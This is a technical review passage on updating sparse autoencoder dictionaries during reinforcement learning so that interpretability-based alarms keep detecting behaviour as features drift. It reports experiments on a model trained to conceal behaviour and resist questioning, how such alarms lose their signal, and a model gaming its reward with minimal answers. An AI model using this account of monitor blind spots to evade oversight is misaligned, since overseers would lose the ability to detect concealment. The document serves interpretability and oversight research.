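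Hoffend ran the model from each stage on the same 3,573 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer conceals the behaviour and the other confesses to it. The table shows each latent's average activation on the concealing answers minus its average on the confessing ones, in thousandths.

| Latent | After documents | After exploitation training | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
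| 53054 | −0.2 | −4.6 | 39.8 |
| 6725 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.2 |
| 33404 | 49.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 |
| 57634 | −17.3 | −36.9 | 17.1 |

Latents 53054 and 6725, which Hoffend associates with deflecting questions, distinguished the answers only after the third stage. Since the text was the same throughout, the change must have come from the model. But Hoffend chose these latents because they responded to concealment in the deceptive model, so they were more likely to look strongest at the end. Hoffend did not test whether they cause concealment, and does not describe any of the stages as online reinforcement learning.

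The measurement may also have missed some activity, because Hoffend averaged the activations over each answer before encoding them. Suppose a latent needs an input above 1 to become active, and its input is 5 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.5, so the latent would appear inactive. The write-up does not describe the model or text used to fit the SAE.

If the pattern is real, an alarm based on latent 33404 after the first stage would have lost about 91% of its signal after the second. Latent 57634 would have been misleading, because it was more active on confessions until the third stage and more active on concealment afterwards. But the same dictionary contained latents that distinguished the final model's concealment, so an overseer could have repaired the alarm by reselecting and relabelling latents, without refitting the dictionary.

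## Updating a dictionary from limited data

An overseer can relabel or reselect latents while the old dictionary still has a latent for the concept. Once it no longer does, the overseer has to update the dictionary itself, and much of the text for the update has to come from the training run.

### What is scarce

A run with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, averaging 1,000 tokens per answer, yields 512,000 tokens per step. At that rate, collecting 5 million tokens takes about ten steps.

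That number makes the data look more plentiful than they are, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If r is the correlation between two answers to one prompt in some quantity, such as how active a latent is, then m answers tell you as much about its average as

m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. With m = 8 and r = 0.5, eight answers are worth about 1.8, and the 512 answers in a step are worth about 114. The prompts may also be narrow. Ten steps of algebra contain millions of tokens but few examples of anything outside algebra.

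The model also changes while the text accumulates, so activations saved over ten steps come from ten different versions of it. Developers can easily fix this by storing the text and running the latest checkpoint over all of it before refitting. The activations are then current, though the text is still up to ten steps old.

Researchers can also run the new model on text it did not generate, which is nearly unlimited, but the choice of text affects what a dictionary learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs fitted to web text for the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B had no good sparse description of the direction that controls refusal. Fitting a new SAE to chat data fixed this. Web text can keep the dictionary accurate on ordinary features, but text in which the new behaviour occurs is scarce.

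### Warm-start fine-tuning

The simplest way to update a dictionary is to continue training it on the new model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this in 2024 with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the base version of Mistral-7B. They kept the original loss, sparsity penalty and learning rate, raising the rate gradually over the first 5% of the refit and lowering it to zero over the last 20%. Training on 5 million activations was enough to match a dictionary fitted from scratch on 800 million. The refitted dictionary also had fewer active latents per token.

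The refit therefore needed about 160 times less data and computation. The number of updates fell only tenfold, to about 19,500, because each batch held 256 activations instead of 4,096.

The old dictionary also needed little repair. It already worked well on more than 99% of the chat model's activations. The exceptions were mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks, where the values are unusually large. The refit only had to correct this fault, and it used web text rather than the chat model's own answers. It is therefore good evidence that 5 million tokens can repair a dictionary that mostly works, but weak evidence that so few tokens can add new features. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the refitted latents were still interpretable.

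Other dictionaries were in worse condition after fine-tuning:

- Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2B (the first generation), whose weights differed unusually much.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested a version of the same Gemma model that had gone through instruction tuning and then training on Python code. The average cosine between old and new activations was 0.67, and the old dictionary did badly by almost every measure, although some latents still responded as before. In a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics the cosine was 0.96, and the dictionary held up.
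- *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes. At five of six depths, the base model's dictionary worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one fitted to that model. At the deepest, layer 27, it did not.

These are the cases in which an update would matter most, but none of the three studies tried a short refit on them.

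Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, studied short fine-tunes with a different loss. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct every part of an activation equally well, whether or not the model uses it. For the last 25 million tokens of training, Karvonen added a term for the effect on the model's predictions:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

Here KL measures how far the model's predictions change when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x. The software resets α for every batch so that both terms are the same size. This short phase closed 20–50% of the gap in prediction quality between the original activations and the reconstructions, about as much as using the combined loss throughout training.

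In the example run, 25 million tokens would take 49 steps. Fewer may be enough for part of the benefit, since a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which has very few adjustable parameters, gave more than half of it. The sparsest dictionaries, with 20 active latents, had not fully converged by the end of the phase, and the phase had mixed effects on tests of whether latents match concepts. The language model did not change during the experiment, so the results show how much training a refit takes but not whether it can follow drift.

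A linear map can also transfer a dictionary to a new model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted a map between the activations of a small and a larger Pythia model, then used it to initialise the larger model's SAE from the smaller one's. Training from there reached a given level of explained variance with less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the map. The latents also stayed closer to their starting directions than those of a randomly initialised SAE did.

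The same method could help after a model has drifted. A linear map from old to new activations with 4,096 dimensions has about 17 million entries, whereas a dictionary of 131,072 latents has more than a billion, so fitting the map should take far less text. But the map can only describe a change that the features share. If one feature changes direction while the others stay in place and still span the whole space, the only linear map that fits the others is the identity, which misses the one feature's change.

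Another way to save data is to refit only the decoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a few-shot method that freezes the encoder and adapts the decoder to a small set of prompts from the new domain, optionally mixed with stored activations from the old one. Because the encoder is fixed, each latent still responds to the same activations. If a feature has turned by 60 degrees, its latent registers only half the feature's strength. The new decoder column can compensate by pointing in the new direction and being twice as long, which improves steering but not an alarm based on the latent's value.

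### Added latents on a frozen dictionary

Full refitting puts every old latent at risk. An alternative is to freeze the old dictionary and fit a small second one to what the first fails to reconstruct. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the general scheme, called boosting, in which each new SAE learns the error left by the ones before it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, used it to extend a dictionary to new kinds of text. With x̂ as the old reconstruction, their method computes

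e = x − x̂

ê = D′ · BatchTopK(E′x + b′)

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

and then uses x̂ + ê as the full reconstruction. The new encoder E′ reads the whole activation, but its target is only the error e. The second dictionary has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents is active.

The old dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B-Base had 50 active latents per token. For each of three domains, the researchers fitted a separate set of 1,024 additional latents, with 5 active per token. The share of variance explained rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry texts, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian texts, and from 0.693 to 0.774 on United Nations debates.

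They compared this with other ways of adapting the dictionary to the same 1 billion tokens. An extended SAE adds new latents to the old dictionary and trains them while keeping the old ones fixed. SAE stitching refits the whole dictionary, then inserts the 1,024 latents whose directions changed most into the original. The table gives results for the debates.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Active latents, general text | Variance explained, debates | Active latents, debates |
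|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Boosting | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| Extended SAE, random start | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| SAE stitching | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |
| Full refit | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |

The full refit did best on the debates but lost much of its accuracy on general text. A warm start on a narrow set of rollouts could do the same damage, especially to features that never appear in those rollouts. Mixing general text into the refit should help, though Koriagin and colleagues found that boosting still gave a better balance than several such mixtures. Stitching did poorly, so the latents that turned furthest during the refit evidently weren't the ones that held most of the new information. An overseer therefore can't find new features just by looking for latents that moved.

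The new latents seem to represent real features that the old ones missed. A language model's descriptions predicted where the new latents were active somewhat better than where the old ones were. For one new latent about supramolecular structures, the three nearest old latents concerned protein databases, scientific measurements and mineralogy.

The method needs a lot of text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the added latents could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, presumably because they activated where they should not have. The damage became negligible after about 200 million tokens, which is 390 steps of the example run. An overseer could work around some of this, because the old encoder is frozen and its latents have the same values whether or not anyone adds the new reconstruction. Alarms that use the old latents would still work, and only the new latents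 would be unreliable.

All of these tests changed the text but not the model. They are still relevant, since Galichin and colleagues found that changing the text can raise a dictionary's error more than changing the model. But boosting handles a change of direction awkwardly. If a feature turns by an angle t, the frozen latent captures cos t of the feature's strength and a new latent learns the remaining component, with strength sin t. At 60 degrees, the old latent captures 0.50 of the strength and the new one 0.87, so the new latent looks like a new feature.

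When a feature has turned, the old and new latents are active on the same tokens, and the new activation is always tan t times the old. This distinguishes it from a new feature, whose latent has no such fixed ratio to an old one. In a real dictionary the test would be less clean, because other frozen latents may already reconstruct part of the remainder.

Repeated updates also make the dictionary grow. An update every 400 steps in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would add 26 sets of latents. When Koriagin and colleagues used their three sets together, each domain mostly activated its own set, so the number of active latents rose only slightly. Successive batches of rollouts are much more alike than those domains, so all 26 sets could activate on the same token, adding up to 130 active latents.

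### Dictionaries of differences

Most of an activation may be the same before and after training, and a dictionary spends most of its latents on that shared part. A difference dictionary removes it first. Both models read the same text, and the SAE learns to reconstruct only the change. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which applies the method to a small model with a planted backdoor, it has the form

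δ = a_new − a_old

f = ReLU(Eδ + b)

δ̂ = Df + c

Features that keep their strength and direction cancel out of δ. The remainder depends on the kind of drift, and we can work out how δ should align with a changed feature's old direction d. Let s be the old strength, s′ the new strength and d′ the new direction.

| Change in the model | Difference | Its cosine with d |
|---|---|---|
| Feature becomes stronger | (s′ − s) · d | 1 |
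| Feature becomes weaker | (s′ − s) · d | −1 |
| Feature turns by t | s · (d′ − d) | −sin(t/2) |
| New feature | s′ · d′ | Near 0 |

An overseer could in principle sort the changes by comparing each latent of the difference dictionary with the old dictionary. If a feature rotates by 60 degrees, the difference has a cosine of −0.5 with the old feature and is as long as the feature itself. Small rotations are harder to recognise. At 12 degrees the cosine is only −0.10, so the difference is easy to confuse with a new feature, and it is only about a fifth as long as the old one.

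A dictionary that only has to describe changes can be small. Dumas and colleagues' difference dictionary closed 88% of the behavioural gap between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A smaller one with 2,304 latents, the same as the number of activation dimensions, closed 82%. It explained only 76% of the variance in the differences, so much of what it missed may have had little effect on behaviour.

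In preliminary work, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025, *SAE on activation differences*) applied the same idea to base and chat models. They first selected tokens on which the two models' predictions differed sharply, then looked for the latents that most reduced the difference. This order is useful when text is limited because it focuses the analysis on the few tokens where training changed the model's behaviour.

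*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tests how well a difference dictionary works when trained on little data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and training only the thin matrices. Prasanth K trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fitted a dictionary of 16,384 latents to each adapter's differences at each of six layers. Each of the 24 dictionaries was trained on only about 1 million activations, roughly what the example run produces in two steps.

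On new text, the reconstruction error was 0.34 to 0.65 times as long as the difference, so roughly 12% to 43% of the difference's squared length was unexplained. This is encouraging for so little data. But low-rank changes may be unusually easy to describe, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without adapters produces updates of nearly full rank.

The paper's main claim, that base-model dictionaries capture almost nothing of what the adapters add, has much less support. When Prasanth K passed the differences through Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the base model, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference, which is worse than guessing zero. But those dictionaries were trained on whole activations and add a fixed offset to every reconstruction. That offset could easily swamp a short difference, and the error was largest at the layer where the differences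 were shortest. A fairer test would encode the old and new activations separately and check whether the two reconstructions differ by δ.

The comparison of directions is no stronger as evidence. On average, a latent's best match in Gemma Scope had a cosine of about 0.071. The paper calls this slightly above a chance level of about zero, but chance for a best match among 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions is about 0.067. Most of the latents therefore matched no better than random directions would. They might represent something foreign to the base model, but latents that never became active and kept their random starting directions would produce the same numbers. Knowing the share of dead latents would help decide between these explanations.

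Prasanth K also acknowledges that two dictionaries for the unchanged model were not compared. Nor could anybody check whether the latents affect behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts.

### Online dictionary learning with forgetting

The methods so far collect a batch of text, fit, and stop. Online dictionary learning updates the dictionary with every new sample and keeps a compressed memory of earlier ones. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, developed the standard version for images, long before SAEs for language models. It has no encoder. For each new activation x, it finds the list of latent values α that minimises

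½ ‖x − Dα‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|

It then updates two running statistics:

A ← βA + ααᵀ

B ← βB + xαᵀ

A records how strongly each pair of latents has been active together, and B records which activations each latent has helped to reconstruct. The factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks the old records before the new ones come in. Finally, the method adjusts each direction dⱼ in turn, using column j of each matrix:

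uⱼ = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ) / Aⱼⱼ

dⱼ ← uⱼ / max(1, ‖uⱼ‖)

If latent j is always active alone, uⱼ is bⱼ / Aⱼⱼ. This is a weighted average of the activations on which the latent was active, with each activation divided by the latent's value and weighted by the square of that value. When latents are active together, the term Daⱼ accounts for what the other latents explain. The update doesn't need a learning rate or stored copies of old activations.

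Mairal and colleagues set the forgetting factor at sample t to

βₜ = (1 − 1/t)^ρ

so that by time t, sample i has a weight of (i/t)^ρ. If ρ is 0, nothing fades. If ρ is 1 and a feature turns after 1,000 steps, samples from after the turn make up 75% of the memory by step 2,000. If the feature turns after 5,000 steps, reaching 75% takes until step 10,000. The method therefore adapts ever more slowly. Its designers introduced ρ to speed up learning on large, stable datasets, not to follow a moving target, and their proof of convergence covers only the version without forgetting, on samples from a single fixed distribution. Part of that proof shows that the dictionary's movement per sample shrinks in proportion to 1/t. That is desirable if the data never change, but harmful if the model keeps drifting.

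A constant factor would suit reinforcement learning better. With β = 0.9 per training step, the memory holds the equivalent of ten steps, or about 5 million tokens in the example run. After a feature turns, 35% of the memory still comes from before the turn ten steps later, and about 10% does after 22 steps.

Latents that the rollouts never activate keep their directions despite forgetting, because their entries in A and B shrink by the same factor and the update depends only on the ratio between them. After 50 steps, however, only 0.5% of the original record is left, and a few accidental activations can outweigh it and change the latent's direction. If a feature turns so far that its latent stops activating, the latent gets no new data and can't follow the feature.

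A dictionary needs spare latents to represent new features. Mairal and colleagues mention the common practice of replacing unused directions with randomly chosen samples. Garg, Rish and colleagues (2017), in *Neurogenesis-Inspired Dictionary Learning*, let the dictionary grow instead. Whenever the correlation between new samples and their reconstructions falls below a threshold, their method adds random directions, with more added when the fit is worse. A penalty on the length of each direction shrinks the useless ones to zero. On images and text whose content changed over time, this method did considerably better than a fixed-size dictionary.

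Both devices carry risks for oversight. A replaced latent keeps its number but no longer represents the same feature, so the software would have to remove its old label. The penalty removes directions that contribute little to reconstruction, which could include a rare feature that an overseer wants to watch. As shown earlier, an average measure of fit hardly changes when a rare new feature appears.

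Scale is another obstacle. A typical problem in the paper by Mairal and colleagues has 200 directions and signals of 100 numbers. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, A would have 17 billion entries, although most would be zero. Solving for α on every token also takes longer than one pass through an SAE's encoder. Keeping the encoder and using A and B only to update the decoder would be faster, but the encoder would no longer match the updated decoder.

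### Comparing the methods

| Method | Text used in tests | Old labels | Change of direction | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 5 million tokens | At risk, since every latent can move | Follows it if the latent still responds | Only if some latent is free to learn them |
| Added latents | 1 billion tokens per domain | Safe from the update | Splits the feature between an old and a new latent | Yes |
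| Difference dictionary | About 1 million activations in the smallest test | Safe from the update | Gives it a latent of its own | Yes |
| Online learning with forgetting | Images, text and genetic data | Fairly safe at first if the rollouts do not activate the latent | Follows it gradually | Only with replaced or added latents |

Freezing a latent prevents the update from moving it, but its label can still be wrong if the model's feature has changed.

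The amounts of text are not directly comparable, because one test used five million tokens to repair a dictionary that was nearly right and another used a billion to extend one to Russian. The difference dictionary looks the most efficient for finding out what changed, but it describes only changes, not the model's current state, so an overseer would still need another dictionary to read transcripts. A developer could use the difference dictionary to find new directions, then add those to the frozen dictionary as extra latents. This combination is untested.

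There is almost no evidence from online reinforcement learning. Warm-start refitting is the only one of the four that researchers have applied to a series of reinforcement learning checkpoints. They did so in the null-step experiments, where refitting itself caused most of the measured movement. Those experiments measured drift but did not test whether the refitted dictionaries made better monitors. Dumas and colleagues used their difference dictionary to compare a base model with a chat model that had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Prasanth K's adapters learned from supervised examples alone. Koriagin and colleagues tested added latents only on new domains, and the work on online dictionary learning did not use language model activations.

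### Rollouts sorted by reward

Reinforcement learning provides a score for every answer, which ordinary text lacks. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used these scores to choose which rollouts a dictionary learns from, hoping to find features of good reasoning, but what they found mostly reflected something other than good reasoning.

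The training data came from a public collection of GRPO rollouts with rewards between −1 and 3. It consisted of 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2 ("good") and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 ("bad"). A JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents was then fitted to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on these answers. The reward was used to select the answers but was not part of the SAE's loss.

The silhouette score measures how well the latents separated good answers from bad ones, and is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 with all latents. It rose to 0.79 with only the latents that individually distinguished good from bad answers, projected onto a simpler map. A high score was to be expected, because these latents had been chosen for separating the same answers.

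Nagilla and colleagues then checked what else distinguished the groups. They found that 99% of the good answers had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All the good answers closed their reasoning section, but only 83% of the bad ones did. The median length was 1,211 words for good answers and 453 for bad ones. The table shows how well simple classifiers could tell the groups apart without using data from inside the model. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

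| Information given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

The latents that seemed to track good reasoning therefore mostly tracked whether the model had written a complete answer. Du and colleagues saw something similar in their reinforcement learning run, where the latents with the largest growth controlled the format of the answer.

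A public SAE fitted to ordinary text had no latents that separated the groups, so the separation depended on fitting the dictionary to these rollouts. It may not have depended on the reward, because an SAE fitted to unsorted rollouts might have learned the same latents, and Nagilla and colleagues did not fit one. They fitted the dictionary in only 500 updates with batches of 16. They ran no SAE across checkpoints, so the experiment does not concern drift.

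An overseer who wants to use rewards could compare only answers that are similar in form, such as right and wrong answers to the same prompt that have similar lengths and both end in a box. GRPO naturally produces such pairs, but keeping only these would discard many rollouts and leave even less text for the refit.

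## When to update, and how to check that a new feature is real

Every update uses scarce text and can change latents that still worked, so a developer needs to know when the dictionary has become bad enough to justify one. Checking takes much less compute than refitting. *SAEPO* (2026) applied a frozen SAE to every batch of rollouts while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which took 0.77 seconds of a 92-second training step. Fitting the SAE had taken 8.1 GPU-hours, longer than the whole 250-step run on the same kind of GPU.

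### Two monitoring sets

A developer can apply the old dictionary to the same prompts and answers at every checkpoint, so any change in the readings comes from the model. The developer can also apply it to the current rollouts, where the readings reflect changes in both the model and the text it generates.

The SAEPO researchers tested their dictionary by feeding the same mathematics rollouts to the model before and after training and comparing each activation with its reconstruction. After training with GRPO, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.957 to 0.932, which means the unexplained share of an activation's squared length rose from about 8.4% to 13.1%. Of the 1,000 latents that were most often active in the base model, 94.3% were still in the top 1,000 after training. Those 1,000 are only 1.5% of the dictionary, so this result doesn't show whether rarer features were also stable.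 The training method also used the latents to decide how much credit each token received, so features might drift differently in an ordinary run.

A fixed set can be too small, or its activations can be averaged too heavily. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averages the activations from 115 neutral prompts before encoding them with a frozen SAE of 256 latents. This may be enough to detect a broad change in the model, but a feature active on only one prompt adds less than 1% of its strength to the average.

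| Error on fixed text | Error on current rollouts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No common feature has changed much, though rare ones may have |
| Steady | Rises | The text has changed, or the model has changed in ways that only the new text brings out |
| Rises | Steady | The model has changed mainly on text it no longer writes |
| Rises | Rises | The model has changed, and the text may have changed too |

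When the error rises on the rollouts, running the old model on them as well shows whether the text is the main cause.

One run that Du and colleagues describe shows why a monitor needs more than rollouts. The model's answers to its training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write little more than the answer tag. It still wrote solutions of normal length to other mathematics problems, and its arithmetic latents remained stable. A monitor that used only rollouts would have lost 96% of its text, and its results would have suggested a drastic change in the model. A fixed set of full solutions would have shown whether the model still processed ordinary mathematics as before.

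### What a rise in error means

The decision to update should depend on the staleness penalty, the part of the reconstruction error that a refit would remove. A rise in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not show that a refit will help, because the activations may have become harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. If FVU rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and a trial refit lowers it only to 0.25 on held-out text, the staleness penalty is 0.01 and an update would achieve little.

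A dictionary deteriorates somewhat with any further training of the model, so Gupte and colleagues trained control models on real text. In reinforcement learning, a run with shuffled rewards could serve as the control. Gupte and colleagues also found that the widest of their three Pythia dictionaries deteriorated most. A developer who uses a large dictionary to catch rare features may therefore have to update it more often.

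As shown earlier, the average error barely changes when a dictionary fails on rare tokens, so the developer should measure FVU separately for mathematics, code, refusals, tool calls and other contexts, and track the worst result as well as the average. The worst result needs a higher threshold, because the highest of 50 equally noisy readings is on average about 2.2 standard errors too high even if nothing has changed. Repeated samples from one checkpoint can show how high the worst result gets from noise alone.

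These measurements can also determine how often to update. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) describes a similar problem in orthogonal fine-tuning, which restricts weight changes to rotations. The software lets small departures from an exact rotation build up and then corrects them. On one task, the departure was 0.21 in the first epoch and 0.011 in the tenth, so a fixed schedule corrected too rarely at first and too often later. Correcting only when the departure exceeded a threshold avoided this and added at most 1.6% to the time per step. Feature drift may also be fastest early in training, since Du and colleagues found that most of the amplification came in the first 50 steps.

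### How much text a rare feature needs

If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that n tokens contain no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens, a sample must contain about 3/p tokens. For a feature active on 1 token in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tokens, and a sample of 5 million would contain about 50 examples. The 20,000 tokens that Stecher and colleagues used to match latents would have an 18% chance of containing at least one.

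Sampling from real rollouts takes more text because examples come in clusters. If the feature stays active for ten tokens at a time, it has only one separate occurrence for every ten active tokens. A 95% chance of catching at least one occurrence therefore takes 3 million tokens, and 5 million tokens contain only about five occurrences. If the eight answers to each prompt also count as only 1.8 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the text required for that 95% chance rises from 3 million to roughly 13 million tokens, or 26 steps of the example run.

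Well-chosen prompts can reduce these numbers. If the feature is active on 1 token in 1,000 in tests that tempt the model to cheat, about 3,000 independent tokens from those tests are enough to find an example. However, this works only for behaviour the developer already suspects.

### How far back to look

Including older steps in a refit provides more examples but makes the result less current. A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a developer estimates a feature's direction by averaging over the last w steps, and each step gives an estimate with noise variance s². The average then has variance s²/w. If the direction moves steadily by v per step, the average reflects its position about w/2 steps ago, which adds a squared error of v²w²/4. The total error is

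s²/w + v²w²/4

Its derivative, −s²/w² + v²w/2, is zero when

w = ∛(2s²/v²)

For s = 1 and v = 0.01, the best window is about 27 steps, with a total error of 0.055. A window of 5 steps gives 0.20 and one of 100 steps gives 0.26. These values are only an illustration, since s and v would have to come from measurements of the run.

If the feature moves ten times faster, the best window shrinks to about 6 steps. If it moves by the original amount per step but in random directions, the lag error is about v²w/3, and the best window grows to about 173 steps. Rerunning the latest checkpoint over the stored text allows a longer window, because the lag then comes only from changes in the text.

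### CALIPER

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, address a related problem: how much new data to collect after a sudden change before retraining a model. Their test, CALIPER, begins after a separate detector has raised an alarm. It uses only the data since the alarm and works as follows:

1. Take the second-latest sample and weight each earlier one by e^(−θr), where r is its scaled distance from that sample. A larger θ gives nearby samples more influence.
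2. At the largest θ, compute the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a sample's weight. Continue only if this is at least C(d + 1), where d is the number of measured quantities and C is a chosen constant.
3. For each of several values of θ, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the latest sample, and add its error to a running total.
4. Retrain once the total error never increases from one value of θ to the next larger one. This suggests that similar states now lead to similar outcomes, so there is a pattern to learn.

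The researchers compared CALIPER with fixed amounts of 128, 512 and 2,048 samples on data from motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed amount or beat it. No fixed amount was reliable. For one type of neural network, for example, 512 samples gave the best result on the chemical plant and the worst on motion capture.

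CALIPER was designed for data streams and probably wouldn't transfer directly to SAEs. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the effective sample size would have to be at least 4,097 times C. A model's next activation also depends on all the preceding text and on a random choice of token, so the current activation may predict it poorly. And common features could satisfy the test before the data contained a single example of a rare one. A closer equivalent would be to refit the dictionary separately on each half of the new text and accept the update only if both refits contain the same new latents. This would require extra refits, which CALIPER avoids.

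### Five checks for a new feature

Since *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found few model-specific latents after reinforcement learning, most latents that look new after an update may be false alarms. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is real, and a check passes 90% of real candidates and 5% of false ones. Only about 15% of the candidates that pass are real. A second, independent check of the same quality raises this to about 77%. A claimed new feature should therefore pass several:

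1. Its latent changed more than latents do in a null step.
2. It recurs when researchers repeat the fit with other random seeds.
3. The old model lacks the feature on the same text.
4. Its label predicts where the latent is active in held-out rollouts.
5. Strengthening or removing it changes the model's behaviour as the label implies.

The first check needs a strict threshold. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* uses dictionaries of 7,168 latents. If 1% of latents exceed the threshold in a null step, about 72 would pass the check even if the model had learned nothing new.

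For the second check, researchers should compare the latents' activity on held-out text as well as their directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that longer training raises the agreement between directions, while agreement in what activates the latents and what effects they have lags behind. To learn whether a feature is peculiar to one reinforcement learning run, researchers would have to repeat the run, because retraining the dictionary with new seeds can't show this.

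The third check requires more than showing that the latent is inactive in the old model, because that model may represent the concept in another direction. Researchers could look for the concept by fitting a dictionary or training a simple classifier on the old model's activations. If they find no tokens where the feature is active in a sample of 5 million independent tokens, they can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 1 in 1.7 million tokens of that kind of text.

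*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why the last two checks need separate data. The researchers used 60% of their data to fit SAEs to Pythia models, 20% to label latents and 20% to test interventions. At each of four combinations of model and layer, they took the 150 latents most strongly associated with a particular next token. They then removed each latent and checked whether this hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of equally active control latents. A strong association is therefore useful evidence, but more than half of the latents evaluated had no detectable effect specific to their label.

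A latent can match a feature's direction exactly and still have no causal effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77% of the features that a poor SAE appeared to recover were causally inert. The figure was 9% in an excellent SAE, and some inert latents had a cosine similarity of about 1 with the feature they matched.

These checks are needed even when a dictionary scores well overall. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. The best of these trailed fully trained SAEs by 12–13% on explained variance, but by about 1–5% on tests of classification and causal editing. A developer could test the whole set of checks by adding a known artificial direction to the new model's activations on a few tokens and seeing whether the update finds it.

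### The checks applied to a tool-use feature

Shportko and colleagues presented the tool-use latent described earlier as specific to reinforcement learning. The evidence supports some parts of that claim better than others.

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds a null step | No reported crosscoder for two copies of the same model | Untested |
| Recurs across seeds | Strong single latents at seven of nine layers, but no reported repeats with other seeds | Partly supported |
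| Absent from the old model | The design forces the latent to have no direction in the base model | Untested |
| Predicts held-out rollouts | Similar latents distinguish tool prompts from general text, but the test of their labels reused the passages behind those labels | Weakly supported |
| Changes behaviour | A gain of 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 82 | Supported |

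The gain may be inflated, because it is the best result from many combinations of latents and steering strengths, and the researchers did not repeat it on new prompts. Their score also counts a tool choice as correct if the named tool is on the prompt's list, whether or not it suits the request. In their example, the model asked the user for more details before steering. After steering, it invented a request and called a tool to answer it.

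The latent responds mainly to the markers that surround tool calls. Steering with five shared latents produced a gain of 47.5 points, so latents outside the part of the dictionary reserved for the trained model can also influence tool use.

### The complete loop

An adaptive procedure could combine these steps:

1. Before training, fit a dictionary to the starting model on general text and the model's own answers. Run several null steps as a baseline.
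2. During training, apply the frozen dictionary to fixed text and current rollouts. Record the error in each context and the activity of each latent, with more frequent checks near the start.
3. If a reading leaves its normal range, run the old model on the new rollouts to separate changes in the text from changes in the model. If only the use of existing features has changed, relabel the latents and return to step 2.
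4. Otherwise, collect enough text for the rarest feature of interest, run the latest checkpoint over it, and measure how much error a trial refit removes.
5. If the gain justifies an update, warm-start the dictionary or add latents to it, and keep the old version for comparison.
6. Put each apparently new latent through the five checks.
7. Label the latents that pass, add them to the monitor, add examples of them to the fixed text, and return to step 2.

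Researchers have tried the fitting, the null refits and the monitoring on reinforcement learning checkpoints in separate studies, but no study seems to have tested steps 3 to 7 together during an online run. In particular, nobody has shown that repeated updates keep old alarms working while adding real new features in time for an overseer to act on them.

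## Alternatives to tracking features with an updated dictionary

The fourth premise of the case for adaptive feature discovery is that no method requiring fewer resources works as well. Instead of updating a dictionary, a developer could stop features from changing, track a few chosen directions, or do without a dictionary.

### Penalising changes in latents

A KL penalty limits how far a model's outputs move, but its features can still change. *From Weights to Features* penalises changes in the latents themselves. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks by supervised fine-tuning and used a frozen SAE to stop each task from overwriting the ones before. With dᵢ as the average size of latent i's change since a reference version of the model, training minimises

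task loss + β · (1/F) Σ pᵢ · max(0, dᵢ − c)² + α · (1/F) Σ max(0, g · mᵢ − dᵢ)²

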